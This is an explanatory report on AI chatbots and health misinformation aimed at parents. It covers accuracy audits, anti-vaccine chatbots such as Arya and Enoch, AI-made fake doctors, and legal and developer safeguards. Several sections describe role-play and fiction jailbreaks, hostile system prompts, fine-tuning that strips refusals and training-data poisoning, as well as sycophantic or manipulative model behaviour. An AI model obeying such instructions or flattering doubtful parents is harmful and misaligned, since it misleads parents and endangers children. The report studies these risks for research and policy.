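### Questions that contain a doubt

Accuracy tests use neutral questions, but a worried parent may ask, "Why are they hiding the side effects?" Models sometimes agree with users at the expense of accuracy, which researchers call sycophancy. A sycophantic chatbot could score well on these tests and still confirm a parent's fears.

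In October 2026, *CHIBE tested ChatGPT on measles vaccine questions* (Ross, 2026) described an informal test by a behavioural economics centre at the University of Pennsylvania. Pennsylvania had recorded over 1,000 measles cases that year. The centre asked ChatGPT whether to vaccinate a child, whether the vaccine causes autism and whether it contains toxic ingredients. ChatGPT strongly recommended vaccination, explained what each ingredient was for and reported that the best evidence shows no link with autism.

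The staff then asked for help refusing the vaccine. When they asked what a parent could tell a doctor to support that decision, ChatGPT suggested bringing the child's medical history and offered to prepare questions or go through the evidence behind each concern. It found a paediatric practice in Philadelphia that accepts unvaccinated children, but said this didn't mean the practice would sign an exemption.

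One reply was less helpful. Asked for key papers on the health risks of the MMR vaccine, ChatGPT wrote that it would separate papers on real side effects from papers that later research had contradicted or journals had retracted, but it listed no papers. In another reply, it did mention real side effects, including fever, rash and, rarely, seizures caused by fever. A parent who already suspects a cover-up might take the missing list as proof of one.

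ChatGPT helped more readily with persuasion in favour of the vaccine. When the staff asked how behavioural science could help convince a sceptical relative, it offered five approaches. One was to have the relative imagine regretting each choice, comparing a sore arm after the vaccine with serious illness after an exposure to measles. ChatGPT described the illness as the larger but less likely harm. Without that qualification, the comparison could easily become an exaggerated appeal to fear if used on a frightened parent.

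The blog post doesn't give the version of ChatGPT or how many times the staff asked each question. Chatbots can answer the same question differently each time, so one set of replies is weak evidence of what most parents would see.

Laily, Schwab-Reese and colleagues ran a more systematic audit in February 2025 (*Examining Artificial Intelligence Chatbots’ Responses in Providing Human Papillomavirus Vaccine Information*, 2026). They based questions about the HPV vaccine on items from a scale that measures belief in vaccine conspiracies, such as the claim that companies cover up the dangers of vaccines. They put these questions, along with common search queries, to ChatGPT, Claude, DeepSeek and the health chatbot Docus, in two conversations each. Every reply was neutral or in favour of vaccination, and the researchers found no invented information or wrong figures.

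But some of the links were broken or irrelevant, and the replies were hard to read. Their average reading level ranged from US 11th grade to beyond 12th grade, while the researchers considered 8th grade suitable for the general public. The simulated users were 22-year-olds asking about a vaccine for themselves. A parent may have different doubts, such as whether a child is too young.

How firmly a chatbot rejects false claims on one subject is a poor guide to how firmly it rejects them on another. In *Just Asking Questions*, FitzGerald, Riedlinger and colleagues (2025) questioned several chatbots in November 2024 as a "casually curious" user would. They asked about nine conspiracy theories, using both neutral questions and leading ones such as "Why did the CIA kill JFK?" The safeguards differed markedly between chatbots and between theories, and seemed strongest where the theory was racist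 or concerned a national trauma such as the September 11 attacks. None of the theories was about vaccines, so the study can't show how these chatbots would have responded to a parent's suspicions about them.

FitzGerald and colleagues also warn that bluntly refusing to discuss a theory may do nearly as much harm as endorsing it. On that view, a chatbot should answer a worried mother's concern without agreeing with her or ending the conversation. ChatGPT's offer to go through the evidence comes close to this.

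These audits are reassuring about single questions but less informative about how chatbots respond to a parent who keeps objecting. A stronger test would ask the same question many times, vary only how doubtful the parent sounds, and continue each conversation for many turns. It would also check for paltering, such as a reply that dwells on rare side effects. Tests in which someone openly orders a model to write disinformation don't measure how it responds to a hesitant parent, who is asking for advice.

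### When the government runs the chatbot

On 29 September 2026, the White House launched a chatbot on America.gov, promising "simple answers only from official government sources". The same day, Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. told a summit that AI can give patients a better-informed second opinion than any doctor in the country. Céline Gounder, a doctor and CBS News correspondent, asked the chatbot 37 questions on autism, vaccines and other health topics. *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions* (Gounder, 2026) reports that it got some things right and others wrong.

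Restricting a chatbot to official sources makes it less likely to repeat a rumour from social media. But its answers can be only as good as those sources, and its health answers cite agencies that Kennedy runs. If an agency published a misleading page about a vaccine, the chatbot could summarise the page accurately and still mislead a parent, who would have little reason to doubt an official citation. The tests in Poland and by Chen and colleagues might not detect such an error, because they too rely heavily on official guidance for the correct answers.

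A deployer can also change a chatbot's answers for all users at once. At first, the America.gov chatbot contradicted President Trump's false claim to have won the 2020 election. Within about two days it had stopped answering some political questions, though it still corrected other claims, according to The Straits Times' *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026). The change led to speculation that the administration had interfered. Answers about health could change just as quickly, so an audit shows only how a chatbot answered on the day of the test.

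### Illness, sleep and mental health

Parents ask chatbots about much more than vaccines. *Is it a Reliable Guide* (Erol and Erol, 2026) collected written accounts from 30 parents in Türkiye who had children under three and already used AI for questions about them. Nearly half used it daily. The parents asked about symptoms, sleep, colic, meals and difficult behaviour, and whether a child's height and weight were normal. "I started using it when my child first got sick," one wrote. Another had AI interpret ultrasound and test results while waiting for a doctor's appointment.

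Most parents in one study said they weighed chatbots' answers against their own experience and professional advice, but some applied the answers directly. Many felt calmer, while others felt more anxious or distrustful. Feeling calmer is useful if a baby is healthy but could delay a visit to the doctor if the baby is ill. The study recruited parents through personal networks, and most of the parents had university degrees. It did not check whether the advice they received was correct.

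Accurate answers about vaccines don't show that chatbots will answer these other questions accurately. A vaccination schedule is the same for most children of a given age, and a chatbot can look it up. But its advice on whether a feverish baby needs a doctor depends on what the parent has noticed and thinks to mention. The right dose of a medicine may depend on the child's weight and the medicine's strength. A fair test of such advice would have to include parents who leave out something important.

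Parents seem to prefer a specialised chatbot to a general one for a child's long-term illness. In *Exploring the Acceptance and Opportunities of Using a Specific Generative AI Chatbot*, a small study of families of children with rheumatic conditions, parents rated how likely they were to use each from 1 to 5. The median was 4 for a chatbot designed for the condition and 3 for ChatGPT. Only 14 of the parents had ever used an AI chatbot, so most were rating something they had not tried.

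Parents are more reluctant about mental health. In November 2025, researchers at Harvard and Boston Children's Hospital surveyed 572 US parents of children aged 5 to 17 (Powell, 2026, *Mental health chatbots for kids?*). About 76% were uncomfortable with the idea of AI-led therapy for their child. Accurate diagnosis was among their greatest concerns, well ahead of cost and waiting times. Parents who used chatbots for everyday tasks were no more comfortable with the idea than other parents, so getting used to AI may not be enough to change their minds.

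Parents may not get to make that decision. According to another study that Powell cites, 19% of people aged 12 to 21 have used a chatbot for mental health advice, often without telling their parents. Young patients in Massachusetts wait an average of four months for an assessment or treatment, while a general-purpose chatbot answers immediately.

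## Who has used language models to mislead people about health?

Opponents of vaccination have built chatbots that argue against vaccines, and people selling supplements have put many AI-made doctors on social media. A tobacco company has been accused of using AI to flood a public consultation. Some of this material has large audiences, but no one appears to have measured whether any of it changed people's beliefs or kept a child from getting a vaccine.

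The table grades the main cases by what the available reports establish.

| Case | Did it involve a language model? | Did people see it? | Did it change anything? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gab's chatbot Arya | Yes | Yes, but how many asked about vaccines is unknown | Unknown |
| Mike Adams's chatbots | Yes | Probably, but the number of users is unknown | Unknown |
| Facebook health accounts | AI-made, but the tools are unclear | Very probably | Unknown |
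| Adverts with fake doctors | AI-made, but the tools are unclear | Yes | Doctors warn that patients are losing money |
| Responses to an EU tobacco consultation | Reportedly | Officials received them | Complaints and political protest |

Mistakes alone don't count as misuse. The errors Gounder found in America.gov's health answers, for example, don't show that anyone set out to mislead.

### Chatbots that argue against vaccines

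The clearest evidence of intent concerns Gab, a social network popular with conspiracy theorists and far-right extremists. In January 2024 it launched a platform that soon offered 91 chatbot characters. Gilbert reports in WIRED, in *Gab's Racist AI Chatbots Have Been Instructed to Deny the Holocaust*, that the default character, Arya, listed its instructions when prompted. They included "You are against vaccines" and a separate instruction to be against COVID-19 vaccines.

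Chatbots sometimes invent such lists, but Gab's chief executive, Andrew Torba, didn't deny that the company had shaped its chatbots' views, and he presented this as a selling point. WIRED's report shows what position Gab gave the model on vaccines, but not how the model answered questions about them, because the answers it published were about subjects such as the Holocaust, elections and climate change.

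Torba, the platform's chief executive, claimed that it was gaining 100,000 users a week but, when asked for evidence, offered only his own word. Arya has since begun replying to people who tag it on X. Blue Square Alliance Against Hate's *Gab AI* puts the number of replies, on all subjects, in the tens of thousands.

Mike Adams, who founded the website Natural News and the video platform Brighteon, has spent more effort on health. Respectful Insolence's *A quack is launching his own AI chatbot in 2024* (2023), a critic's blog post, quotes the original announcement, which promised a free model on natural medicine by the end of March 2024. In June 2025 the Australian news site Crikey reported on a chatbot called Neo-LLM. Tangermann, summarising Crikey's reporting in *Conspiracy Theorists Are Creating Special AIs to Agree With Their Bizarre Delusions*, writes that the chatbot's training material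 included more than 100,000 Natural News articles. Greece Fact Check (2025) says Adams's supporters trained it, while VICE's *AI chatbots are being programmed to spread conspiracy theories* names Adams as its creator. Greece Fact Check also says that Neo-LLM agrees with its users instead of correcting them, and helps them write anti-vaccine petitions.

Brighteon announced the launch of a model named Enoch in July 2025 (Brighteon, 2025) and released a second version with a wellness "coach" in October. By November, people could download a Brighteon model for free and run it on a phone without an internet connection. On Telegram, Brighteon put the cost of the project at about $2 million and listed the "toxicity" of vaccines among the model's subjects.

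Natural News' *Brighteon AI outperforms Google and X in exposing COVID vaccine risks* (2025) praises the model for describing toxic ingredients in COVID-19 vaccines, including graphene oxide, which the vaccines don't contain. Because this account comes from the model's promoters, it is better evidence of what the model writes than a critic's account would be. Adams may believe these claims, which would make them misinformation rather than disinformation, but a parent who relied on them would be misinformed either way.

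Nobody outside the project seems to know how many people use these chatbots. Tangermann reports that promotional videos for Neo-LLM had tens of thousands of views but the number of downloads was unclear. Two of the November posts on Telegram drew about 100 reactions each. Most readers don't react to a post, so more people than that saw them, but these figures aren't evidence of millions of users.

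Crikey also reported the case most relevant to parents' decisions, a custom chatbot designed to convince parents not to vaccinate their children. Tangermann mentions it without naming its maker. VICE describes persuading hesitant parents as one purpose of custom models such as Neo-LLM, so the two accounts may describe the same chatbot. Neither indicates how many parents used it or what they did afterwards.

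Chatbot answers can also reach people who don't use the chatbot, when others post them online. Crikey found conspiracy theorists posting transcripts of their conversations as "proof" that AI agreed with them. *Uncensored AI* (Thomas and Schumann, 2026) describes the same practice on a larger scale. It cites research by NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, which found that influencers with a combined 3.4 million followers on X had shared screenshots from a chatbot marketed as uncensored. The examples were political, such as the claim that Israeli agents killed Charlie Kirk. When Thomas and Schumann tested the chatbot, it sometimes gave a more careful answer to the same question, which people posting screenshots can leave out.

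### Fake doctors and supplement sellers

Much of the AI-made health content on social media exists to sell something. *From Doctors to Healers* (2026), an investigation by the Spanish fact-checking organisation Maldita.es, identified 232 Facebook profiles and pages that used AI-made content to promote supplements and health guides. They falsely claimed, for example, that fruit can starve cancer and that the mRNA in COVID-19 vaccines causes "turbo cancers".

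Together the accounts had more than 81.5 million followers, by far the largest audience in any of these cases. But one person can follow several of the accounts, some followers may be fake, and Facebook doesn't show every post to every follower. So the vaccine claim's readers could be a small fraction of that total.

A *New York Times* investigation found AI-made doctors and wellness experts promoting supplements on Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, according to a Chinese-language summary, *AI假醫師攻占社群平台 推銷保健品誤導消費者* (Harry, 2026). The adverts were aimed mostly at middle-aged and older American women, so parents of young children were probably not the main target. Such characters mislead people even when the product is harmless, because a virtual persona "cannot have used a product and experienced its benefits", as an official at the US advertising industry's self-regulator told MediaPost (*As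 Fake AI Influencers Grow, NAD Takes Notice*, 2026).

Other advertisers use AI-made likenesses of real doctors. Pelley (2026) reports in *Deepfake doctors peddling bogus cures are becoming more convincing* that Canadian physicians warn that adverts imitating their prominent colleagues are taking patients' money, endangering their health and eroding trust in doctors. The warning is based on doctors' experience, not on a count of patients harmed. The doctors still have no clear way to get the videos removed. Lost trust could affect vaccination, because a parent who has seen a fake paediatrician may be slower to believe a video from a real one.

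Not all of these cases show misuse of language models. Making a fake doctor takes software that produces images, video or speech, but a person could have written the script. *Generative AI and health misinformation* points out that a language model can also write the script, which would let one seller produce many different videos. A viewer can't tell from the finished advert whether a person or a model wrote it.

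### Organised campaigns

States were spreading false claims about vaccines before language models were widely available. Sheppard, Durnell and Haufler (2026), in *From emergence to amplification*, report that Russia has amplified disinformation aimed at Americans about how well vaccines work. They also warn that AI-generated content is making health disinformation worse in general. This doesn't show that a language model wrote the Russian messages.

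The accusations about tobacco policy are more specific. *Philip Morris used AI to flood the European tobacco consultation* (2026), by the anti-smoking group Generation Without Tobacco, draws on a June 2026 report by the Dutch outlet Pointer. The group argues that automatically generated responses presented the company's interests as the views of ordinary citizens. Dutch health organisations filed complaints, and a large majority of the Dutch parliament condemned the campaign. This reaction to the campaign's exposure is the clearest consequence in any of the cases, but it doesn't show that the responses influenced EU policy.

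The Critic, a British magazine, disputes a similar accusation about an EU consultation on tobacco taxes, possibly the same one. That consultation received 18,480 responses. The magazine considers this too few for a professional bot operation, given that the taxes would affect tens of millions of people. An EU consultation on daylight saving time had received 4.6 million. The comparison makes it plausible that many of the responses came from annoyed smokers and vapers. But nobody can tell from a modest total who wrote them, since a company using bots might keep the number low enough to look believable.

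*AI bots are now trying to sabotage public health policies* (Sarwar, 2026), an article about bans on disposable vapes, reports that a separate team of researchers has described "the first documented instance" of large-scale bot interference in a formal public health consultation. If the researchers are right, AI has made an old tactic easier to automate. In 2023, 26% of individual responses to an Australian consultation on vaping contained template text supplied by an industry-led campaign, according to *Quarter of submissions from vape users to Australian inquiry parrot text* (Davey, 2023). Researchers could identify those responses by their repeated wording, which a language model can avoid by wording every response differently.

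In all of these consultations, the targets were officials, not parents. But the same tactic could affect children's health if someone used it in a consultation on school vaccination rules, where officials might mistake fake opposition for the views of local families.

### Text planted for chatbots to repeat

People who don't control a popular chatbot might still influence its answers by publishing misleading text that ends up in its training data or web search results. *Generative AI and health misinformation* describes research by Alber and colleagues in which manipulated training data led medical models to give false explanations and treatment recommendations. The researchers controlled the training, whereas an outsider would have to get enough misleading text past a developer's filters. The experiment doesn't show that anyone has done this to a chatbot parents use.

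Expose Tobacco's *Big Tobacco May Be Influencing AI-Generated Content Online* warns that tobacco companies have funded and published misleading information for years, often without an obvious link to the industry. A chatbot may repeat this material as if it were independent. Much of it was written for human readers, so any such repetition would be a side effect of older publicity rather than a campaign directed at AI.

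The leading chatbots do not argue against vaccines, despite the large amount of anti-vaccine writing online. Natural News itself complains that Google's Gemini 3 and xAI's Grok 4.1 repeat the drug industry's views. In the audit by Laily and colleagues, every reply about the HPV vaccine was neutral or in favour. Adams already had years of articles on the web but still paid for a separate model. But a planted claim about something new might influence chatbots more, because a chatbot searching the web would find fewer reliable pages contradicting it.

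### Does cheap persuasion matter when attention is scarce?

A language model mainly lowers the cost of each additional message for someone who wants to mislead parents. Brighteon spent its $2 million before the first conversation, and a model that runs on a user's own phone costs its maker almost nothing after that. Others could start with far less money by using existing models. In *Assessing the system instruction vulnerabilities*, researchers instructed five existing models to answer health questions falsely, and 88 of the 100 answers were disinformation.

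AI has also made it cheaper to work in several languages, although there is little evidence that this matters. The Facebook accounts that Maldita.es found were in both English and Spanish. But according to research that Sheppard and colleagues describe, Russian campaigns about COVID-19 already adapted their stories to different countries and audiences. AI translation saves money for a state with paid staff, but it probably makes more difference to a lone activist who could not have written in Urdu or Polish before.

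Replying to individual worries is harder without a model. A chatbot can immediately answer a mother who asks about her own daughter's asthma, and continue for as long as she likes, which a website claiming that vaccines are dangerous can't do. The advantage is probably moderate, since in *Just the Facts* a single message written for the participant had most of the effect of a conversation.

A downloaded chatbot is also hard to withdraw, because nobody can recall it from people's phones the way Facebook can delete a page. Brighteon advertises this as protection from censorship.

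Sceptics can argue that language models may add little harm by making false health claims easier to produce, because such claims were already easy to make and persuasive. The myth that the MMR vaccine causes autism is more than twenty years older than ChatGPT. Sheppard and colleagues report that misinformation contributed to measles outbreaks in several US states in 2025, after some communities refused the vaccine for fear of autism. In West Texas, all 54 hospitalised patients with available records were unvaccinated or had an unknown vaccination status, and two of them died.

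On this view, attention is the scarce resource. A parent has limited time to read about vaccines, and publishing another thousand articles doesn't give them more. The known figures for purpose-built chatbots fit this argument, since Adams's project has shown only modest signs of an audience relative to its cost. The eight-week experiment by Velez and colleagues also fits, because many users never encountered the chatbot's arguments.

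People who install Enoch, the Natural News chatbot, have probably already made up their minds about vaccines. It may not convert many of them, but it could keep them from changing their minds. A father with doubts who asks ChatGPT whether the MMR vaccine causes autism would probably get a correct answer, and he loses that chance if he asks Enoch instead.

The argument from attention is weaker where someone already has an audience. The Facebook accounts didn't need to attract 81.5 million followers to a new website, and the influencers with screenshots had built their following before they used the chatbot. Arya answers people in discussions on X, where others can read the reply. In these cases AI produces material for readers who are already on a social network. It is still unclear how much the AI adds, because the same accounts could have posted claims that people wrote.

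Parents might talk at length to a misleading chatbot because it need not seem hostile. Enoch's second version offers wellness coaching. Neo-LLM agrees with its users, and participants in the conspiracy experiments found a model less adversarial when it agreed with them.

A chatbot with a small audience could still do harm if its users live near one another, because measles spreads most easily where many unvaccinated children are in contact. Persuading a few hundred parents in one town not to vaccinate would be more dangerous than persuading the same number across a country. To find out whether this is happening, researchers would need to know who uses these chatbots and compare their children's vaccination records with those of similar families. The chatbots' makers have published no such data, and they can collect little from a model that runs offline.

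## Do safeguards and rules prevent this misuse?

Safeguards and rules prevent some of this misuse. ChatGPT and Claude refused every request for health disinformation in a November 2025 test, but four other popular chatbots often wrote it. Refusals in these apps are weak evidence of how the same developers' models behave when other companies write their instructions. The EU bans AI manipulation that is likely to cause significant harm, and this ban could cover a chatbot that frightens parents into refusing a vaccine. US law would not restrict most such chatbots.

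### Six chatbots, 90 requests each

Modi and colleagues sent each of six chatbots 90 English-language requests for health disinformation. The requests covered six false claims, including that vaccines cause autism. A third were direct, and the rest used role-play or a fictional setting meant to get around the safeguards. Two reviewers counted an answer as disinformation if it presented the false claim as fact, with no correction or disclaimer.

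Menz, Kuderer and colleagues (2024) describe an earlier test, from September 2023, in *Current safeguards, risk mitigation, and transparency measures of large language models*. They sent each chatbot 40 direct requests about two cancer myths, and a quarter of the requests were for text aimed at parents. The table shows the share of requests that produced disinformation in each test.

| Chatbot (model in 2025) | Direct, 2023 | Direct, 2025 | Role-play, 2025 | Fiction, 2025 |
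|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.1) | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini, formerly Bard (Gemini 3.0 Pro) | 93% | 0% | 100% | 93% |
| Copilot (GPT-5) | 0% | 47% | 70% | 83% |
| Meta AI (Llama 4) | 90% (Llama 2 in another app) | 47% | 93% | 80% |
| Grok (Grok 4) | Not tested | 63% | 33% | 83% |

A test limited to direct requests would have ranked Gemini equal to ChatGPT and Claude. Gemini's safeguards apparently responded more to a request's phrasing than to its content. Gemini complied with all 30 role-play requests, which must have included those about vaccines and autism. In December 2023, an earlier Gemini model had refused to claim that vaccines cause autism, even when Menz and colleagues tried role-play and fiction. Google's protection against indirect requests for the vaccine myth therefore seems to have weakened, although its protection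 against direct requests for disinformation improved.

Copilot appears to have got worse over two years, but much of the change happened within weeks. When Menz and colleagues repeated their test after 12 weeks, Copilot wrote the cancer disinformation it had previously refused to write and claimed that vaccines cause autism. They couldn't tell whether Microsoft had removed the safeguards on purpose. ChatGPT improved over the same 12 weeks and now wrote the cancer disinformation only in response to indirect requests. Any of the 2025 rates may have changed just as quickly.

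No failures in 90 requests is a good result, but the true failure rate could still be as high as about 4%. Someone who wants a false article can also ask again. In *Evaluating DeepSeek in Real-World Clinical Scenarios on Performance and Safeguards*, researchers pressed the models for four rounds. Two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek produced nearly all the medical disinformation requested, and a GPT-4o model in Copilot refused in only 15 of 50 cases.

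All six claims in the newer test were also well-known myths, which developers have had years to prepare for. A rumour about a new vaccine might get past safeguards that stop the autism myth. The reviewers also looked only for false claims, so paltering, which misleads people with true statements, would have passed. A safeguard against paltering would be hard to build, because a request for a list of the HPV vaccine's side effects could come from an anti-vaccine campaigner or a nurse writing a consent form.

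### The same model with different instructions

A campaigner who wants to mislead parents could build a chatbot instead of using ChatGPT to write articles. Model developers sell access to their models through an application programming interface (API), which lets other companies build their own chatbots on them. The campaigner could write a system prompt, put the chatbot on a website and wait for parents to ask questions.

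A developer controls the training, the system prompt and the filters in its own app. A company that pays to use the model in its own product writes its own system prompt and may not use the same filters, so preventing misuse there depends more on the model's training.

The tests of consumer apps also differ from this case because the user asked for disinformation. A mother using the campaigner's chatbot asks only whether the measles vaccine is safe, which no filter should block. Only the hidden instructions are harmful, and developers train models to follow a deployer's instructions because honest businesses rely on this. To protect the mother, the model would have to recognise these instructions as an exception.

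In the 2023 test, whether GPT-4 wrote the requested articles depended on the app. ChatGPT and Copilot both ran on GPT-4, but ChatGPT wrote all 40 articles and Copilot wrote none. Menz and colleagues think Copilot probably had extra safeguards. Claude 2 refused in two different apps, which suggests that its protection came from the model itself.

*Assessing the System-Instruction Vulnerabilities of Large Language Models to Malicious Conversion* (Modi, Menz and colleagues, 2025) tested the campaigner's method directly. When told through the API to answer health questions falsely, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3.2 and Grok Beta each gave disinformation in all 20 answers, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so in 8 of 20. According to Cyprus Mail's *It's too easy to make AI chatbots lie about health information* (2025), the answers came with fake citations attributed to real medical journals, so a parent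 who looked for references would have seen them.

The method doesn't require programming skills. The University of South Australia (2025) reports that the researchers also built a disinformation chatbot in OpenAI's GPT Store, where people can share customised versions of ChatGPT. They found public chatbots there that were already giving out health disinformation.

Those models date from 2024 or earlier. More recent evidence comes from a benchmark by Kowal and colleagues, which uses a system prompt to instruct a model to argue for a statement. In the first results, models tried to persuade someone to do harm much more often than they agreed to help with it. GPT-4o tried to persuade a simulated user to commit 59 of 100 plainly harmful acts, such as violence, but refused all 100 requests to help with them. Safeguards that catch requests for help with a dangerous act can therefore miss attempts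 to persuade someone else to commit it.

Reporting the problem seems to have helped for a while. FAR.AI, the research organisation behind the benchmark, gave its results to Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, and *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* reports that their newer models made far fewer attempts. (In 2023, Menz and colleagues had reported their findings to the developers of the chatbots that failed, and none confirmed receiving them.)

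The improvement didn't last at Google. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 almost never argued for plainly harmful acts. Gemini 3 Pro argued for them about 90% of the time, compared with 35% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Setting Gemini 3 Pro to reason for longer cut the rate to about 25%, but a campaigner would choose the shorter setting.

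Vaccine myths are more like the benchmark's conspiracy theories than its violent acts. Even the better models, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, refused only 15–20% of the time when the topic was a conspiracy theory or undermining human control of AI. Yet GPT-5.1 had refused all 90 requests for health disinformation in ChatGPT. The topics differ, so the system prompt may not explain the whole difference. Still, GPT-5.1's refusals in the app didn't mean that it would refuse to argue for other false claims under different instructions. In the later conspiracy experiments by Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, GPT-5.2 nearly always refused, but Claude Opus 4.6 did not.

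A campaigner can also remove a model's safeguards or choose a model that has few. Kowal and colleagues gave GPT-4o extra training through OpenAI's service for customising models. Before the training, it refused to argue for plainly harmful acts in 9% to 39% of cases, depending on the type of act. Afterwards, it refused in at most 2%. *Reproducing FAR.AI's study on LLMs*, a small student project by Begmuratov, found that four freely downloadable models argued for conspiracy theories in 85–100% of cases. The safety training of small models also worked less well in Uzbek, so parents who speak less common languages may have less protection.

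### What developers have promised

Developers' usage policies forbid much of this misuse. Anthropic's, for example, prohibits using Claude to spread false or misleading medical information, and the ban also covers customers who write their own system prompts. But a policy works only if the model refuses or the company catches the customer. Kowal and colleagues concluded that the answers in their first benchmark, written by models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, clearly broke those companies' policies.

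The largest developers also publish frameworks for severe risks, which set out what they will do if a model becomes dangerously capable. Google DeepMind (2025) added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its framework that September. Under the current *Frontier Safety Framework* (Google DeepMind, 2026), a model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations, and if the likely result is additional harm "at severe scale" compared with a world without generative AI.

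If a model reached the threshold, Google DeepMind would have to develop safeguards, test them and make a documented case that the remaining risk was acceptable. An internal body would have to agree before the public could use the model. The company can consider whether a rival's model is equally capable and less protected, since releasing its own would then add less risk. Google DeepMind calls the threshold exploratory and expects to revise it. In the commentary *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, frontierrisk objects that the framework still relies on the company's own judgement, with little outside accountability.

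This threshold is unlikely to help with a single misleading chatbot. It concerns what a model can do at large scale, and a chatbot built on a model well below it could persuade a few hundred parents in one town to refuse the measles vaccine. A model too weak to reach the threshold could also still write whatever a campaigner asked for.

It is also hard to tell how close a model is. In its safety report on Gemini 3 Pro, Google found no significant rise in the model's effectiveness, but found that it tried to manipulate people more often than earlier models. Kowal and colleagues point out that the odds of changing people's beliefs had roughly doubled on average since Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google's study had too few participants to show whether the increase was real, but Kowal and colleagues think it probably was. The much larger experiments by Akbulut and colleagues can't settle the question because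 they didn't include older models.

In April 2025, by contrast, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* removed persuasion from the risks that OpenAI tracks. It had been one of four in the framework's first version. OpenAI now tracks only risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. Harm from vaccine refusal would fit the last condition poorly, because it builds up slowly and many parents can still have the child vaccinated later.

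The blogger thezvi accepts in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that society has to deal with many aspects of persuasion, but doesn't think this excuses OpenAI from tracking it. Shyam Krishna, a researcher at RAND Europe, told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now treat persuasion as a matter for society and regulators, or for its existing rules on how people use its models.

OpenAI said it would instead deal with persuasion through three measures. One restricts the use of its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, but this wouldn't obviously cover a chatbot that gives parents health advice. Another is investigating misuse, which can stop a campaign only after it has started. The third is the Model Spec, which describes how OpenAI's models should behave. The October version of the *Model Spec* (2025) acknowledges that the models "do not yet fully reflect" it.

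Manipulation has since reappeared in *OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework*, which lists it beside cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control over AI. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI names the same four risks, so European regulation may have influenced the list. OpenAI was also rewriting the Preparedness Framework in August 2026, but the reason was that a model had come close to a critical level of hacking ability, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

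### What the law covers

Suppose a group that opposes vaccination puts a chatbot on its website. A mother asks it about the measles vaccine before her son's appointment. The chatbot makes up several deaths from the vaccine in her area and tells her she would never forgive herself if her son were next, so she cancels the appointment.

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The ban applies only if the person makes a decision they would not otherwise have made, and that decision causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to them or someone else. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

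The invented deaths are clearly deceptive, and harm to the son counts even though his mother made the decision. Article 5 can apply even though the chatbot is free. But a regulator would also have to show that the chatbot changed the mother's mind. If she had already intended to cancel, Article 5 would probably not apply.

Significant harm may be the hardest condition to prove. An unvaccinated child is in obvious danger during a measles outbreak, but where measles is rare, most unvaccinated children will never catch it. Similarly, a girl who misses the HPV vaccine will probably not get cervical cancer. A regulator could argue that serious illness becomes likely once thousands of parents have used the chatbot. The European Commission's guidelines on Article 5 support this to some extent, because they include the scale of the harm and whether it can be reversed as factors.

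The EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary code that helps developers of general-purpose models comply with the AI Act. Developers of the most capable models can sign its safety chapter, which commits them to assess and reduce the risk of harmful manipulation, especially of large populations or people who make high-stakes decisions. The code could lead a developer to make its model refuse the group's instructions, but it places no duties on the group.

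The United States has no general federal equivalent of Article 5. The Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive business practices, such as false claims made to sell a supplement. But the group in the example sells nothing, and the Commission has little power over genuine non-profits. The Constitution also protects much false speech. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court rejected the idea that a statement loses protection simply because it is false.

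Two state laws that took effect in January 2026 come closer to covering this misuse. California's AB 489 prohibits AI systems from implying that a licensed health professional is giving the advice. A Texas law bans AI systems that intentionally encourage people to harm themselves or others. A court would have to stretch that wording to cover an AI system that encourages a parent to turn down a vaccine, since the parent is trying to protect the child.

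The table applies these rules to variations on the example. The entries are interpretations, because no court appears to have decided such a case.

| What the chatbot does | EU | US |
|---|---|---|
| Invents deaths and uses guilt to make parents refuse | Probably banned if serious harm is likely enough | Mostly legal if the group sells nothing |
| Does the same to sell a "natural alternative" | As above, and consumer law also applies | The Federal Trade Commission can act |
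| Pretends to be a paediatrician | Deceptive, but Article 5 still requires likely harm | Illegal in California |
| Lists real side effects and leaves out the benefits | Unclear | Mostly legal |
| Openly argues that parents should refuse | Probably legal | Legal |

Regulators have a good reason to leave open argument alone. Parents are entitled to hear criticism of a vaccine, and a government that could ban misleading advice about vaccines could also use that power against accurate criticism. The gap in the middle of the table is harder to defend, because a chatbot that palters (misleads with true statements) can mislead a parent as badly as one that lies. To close that gap, however, a regulator would have to judge which true facts the chatbot should have included.

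Even a clear ban would be difficult to enforce, because the mother has no reason to complain if her son stays healthy and may blame bad luck if he catches measles. Regulators could look for such chatbots by posing as parents, much as researchers have done in audits. If the group rents its model, the developer may be able to act sooner than a court by checking the system prompt and closing the account. The developer has no such control if the group runs a downloaded model on its own computers.
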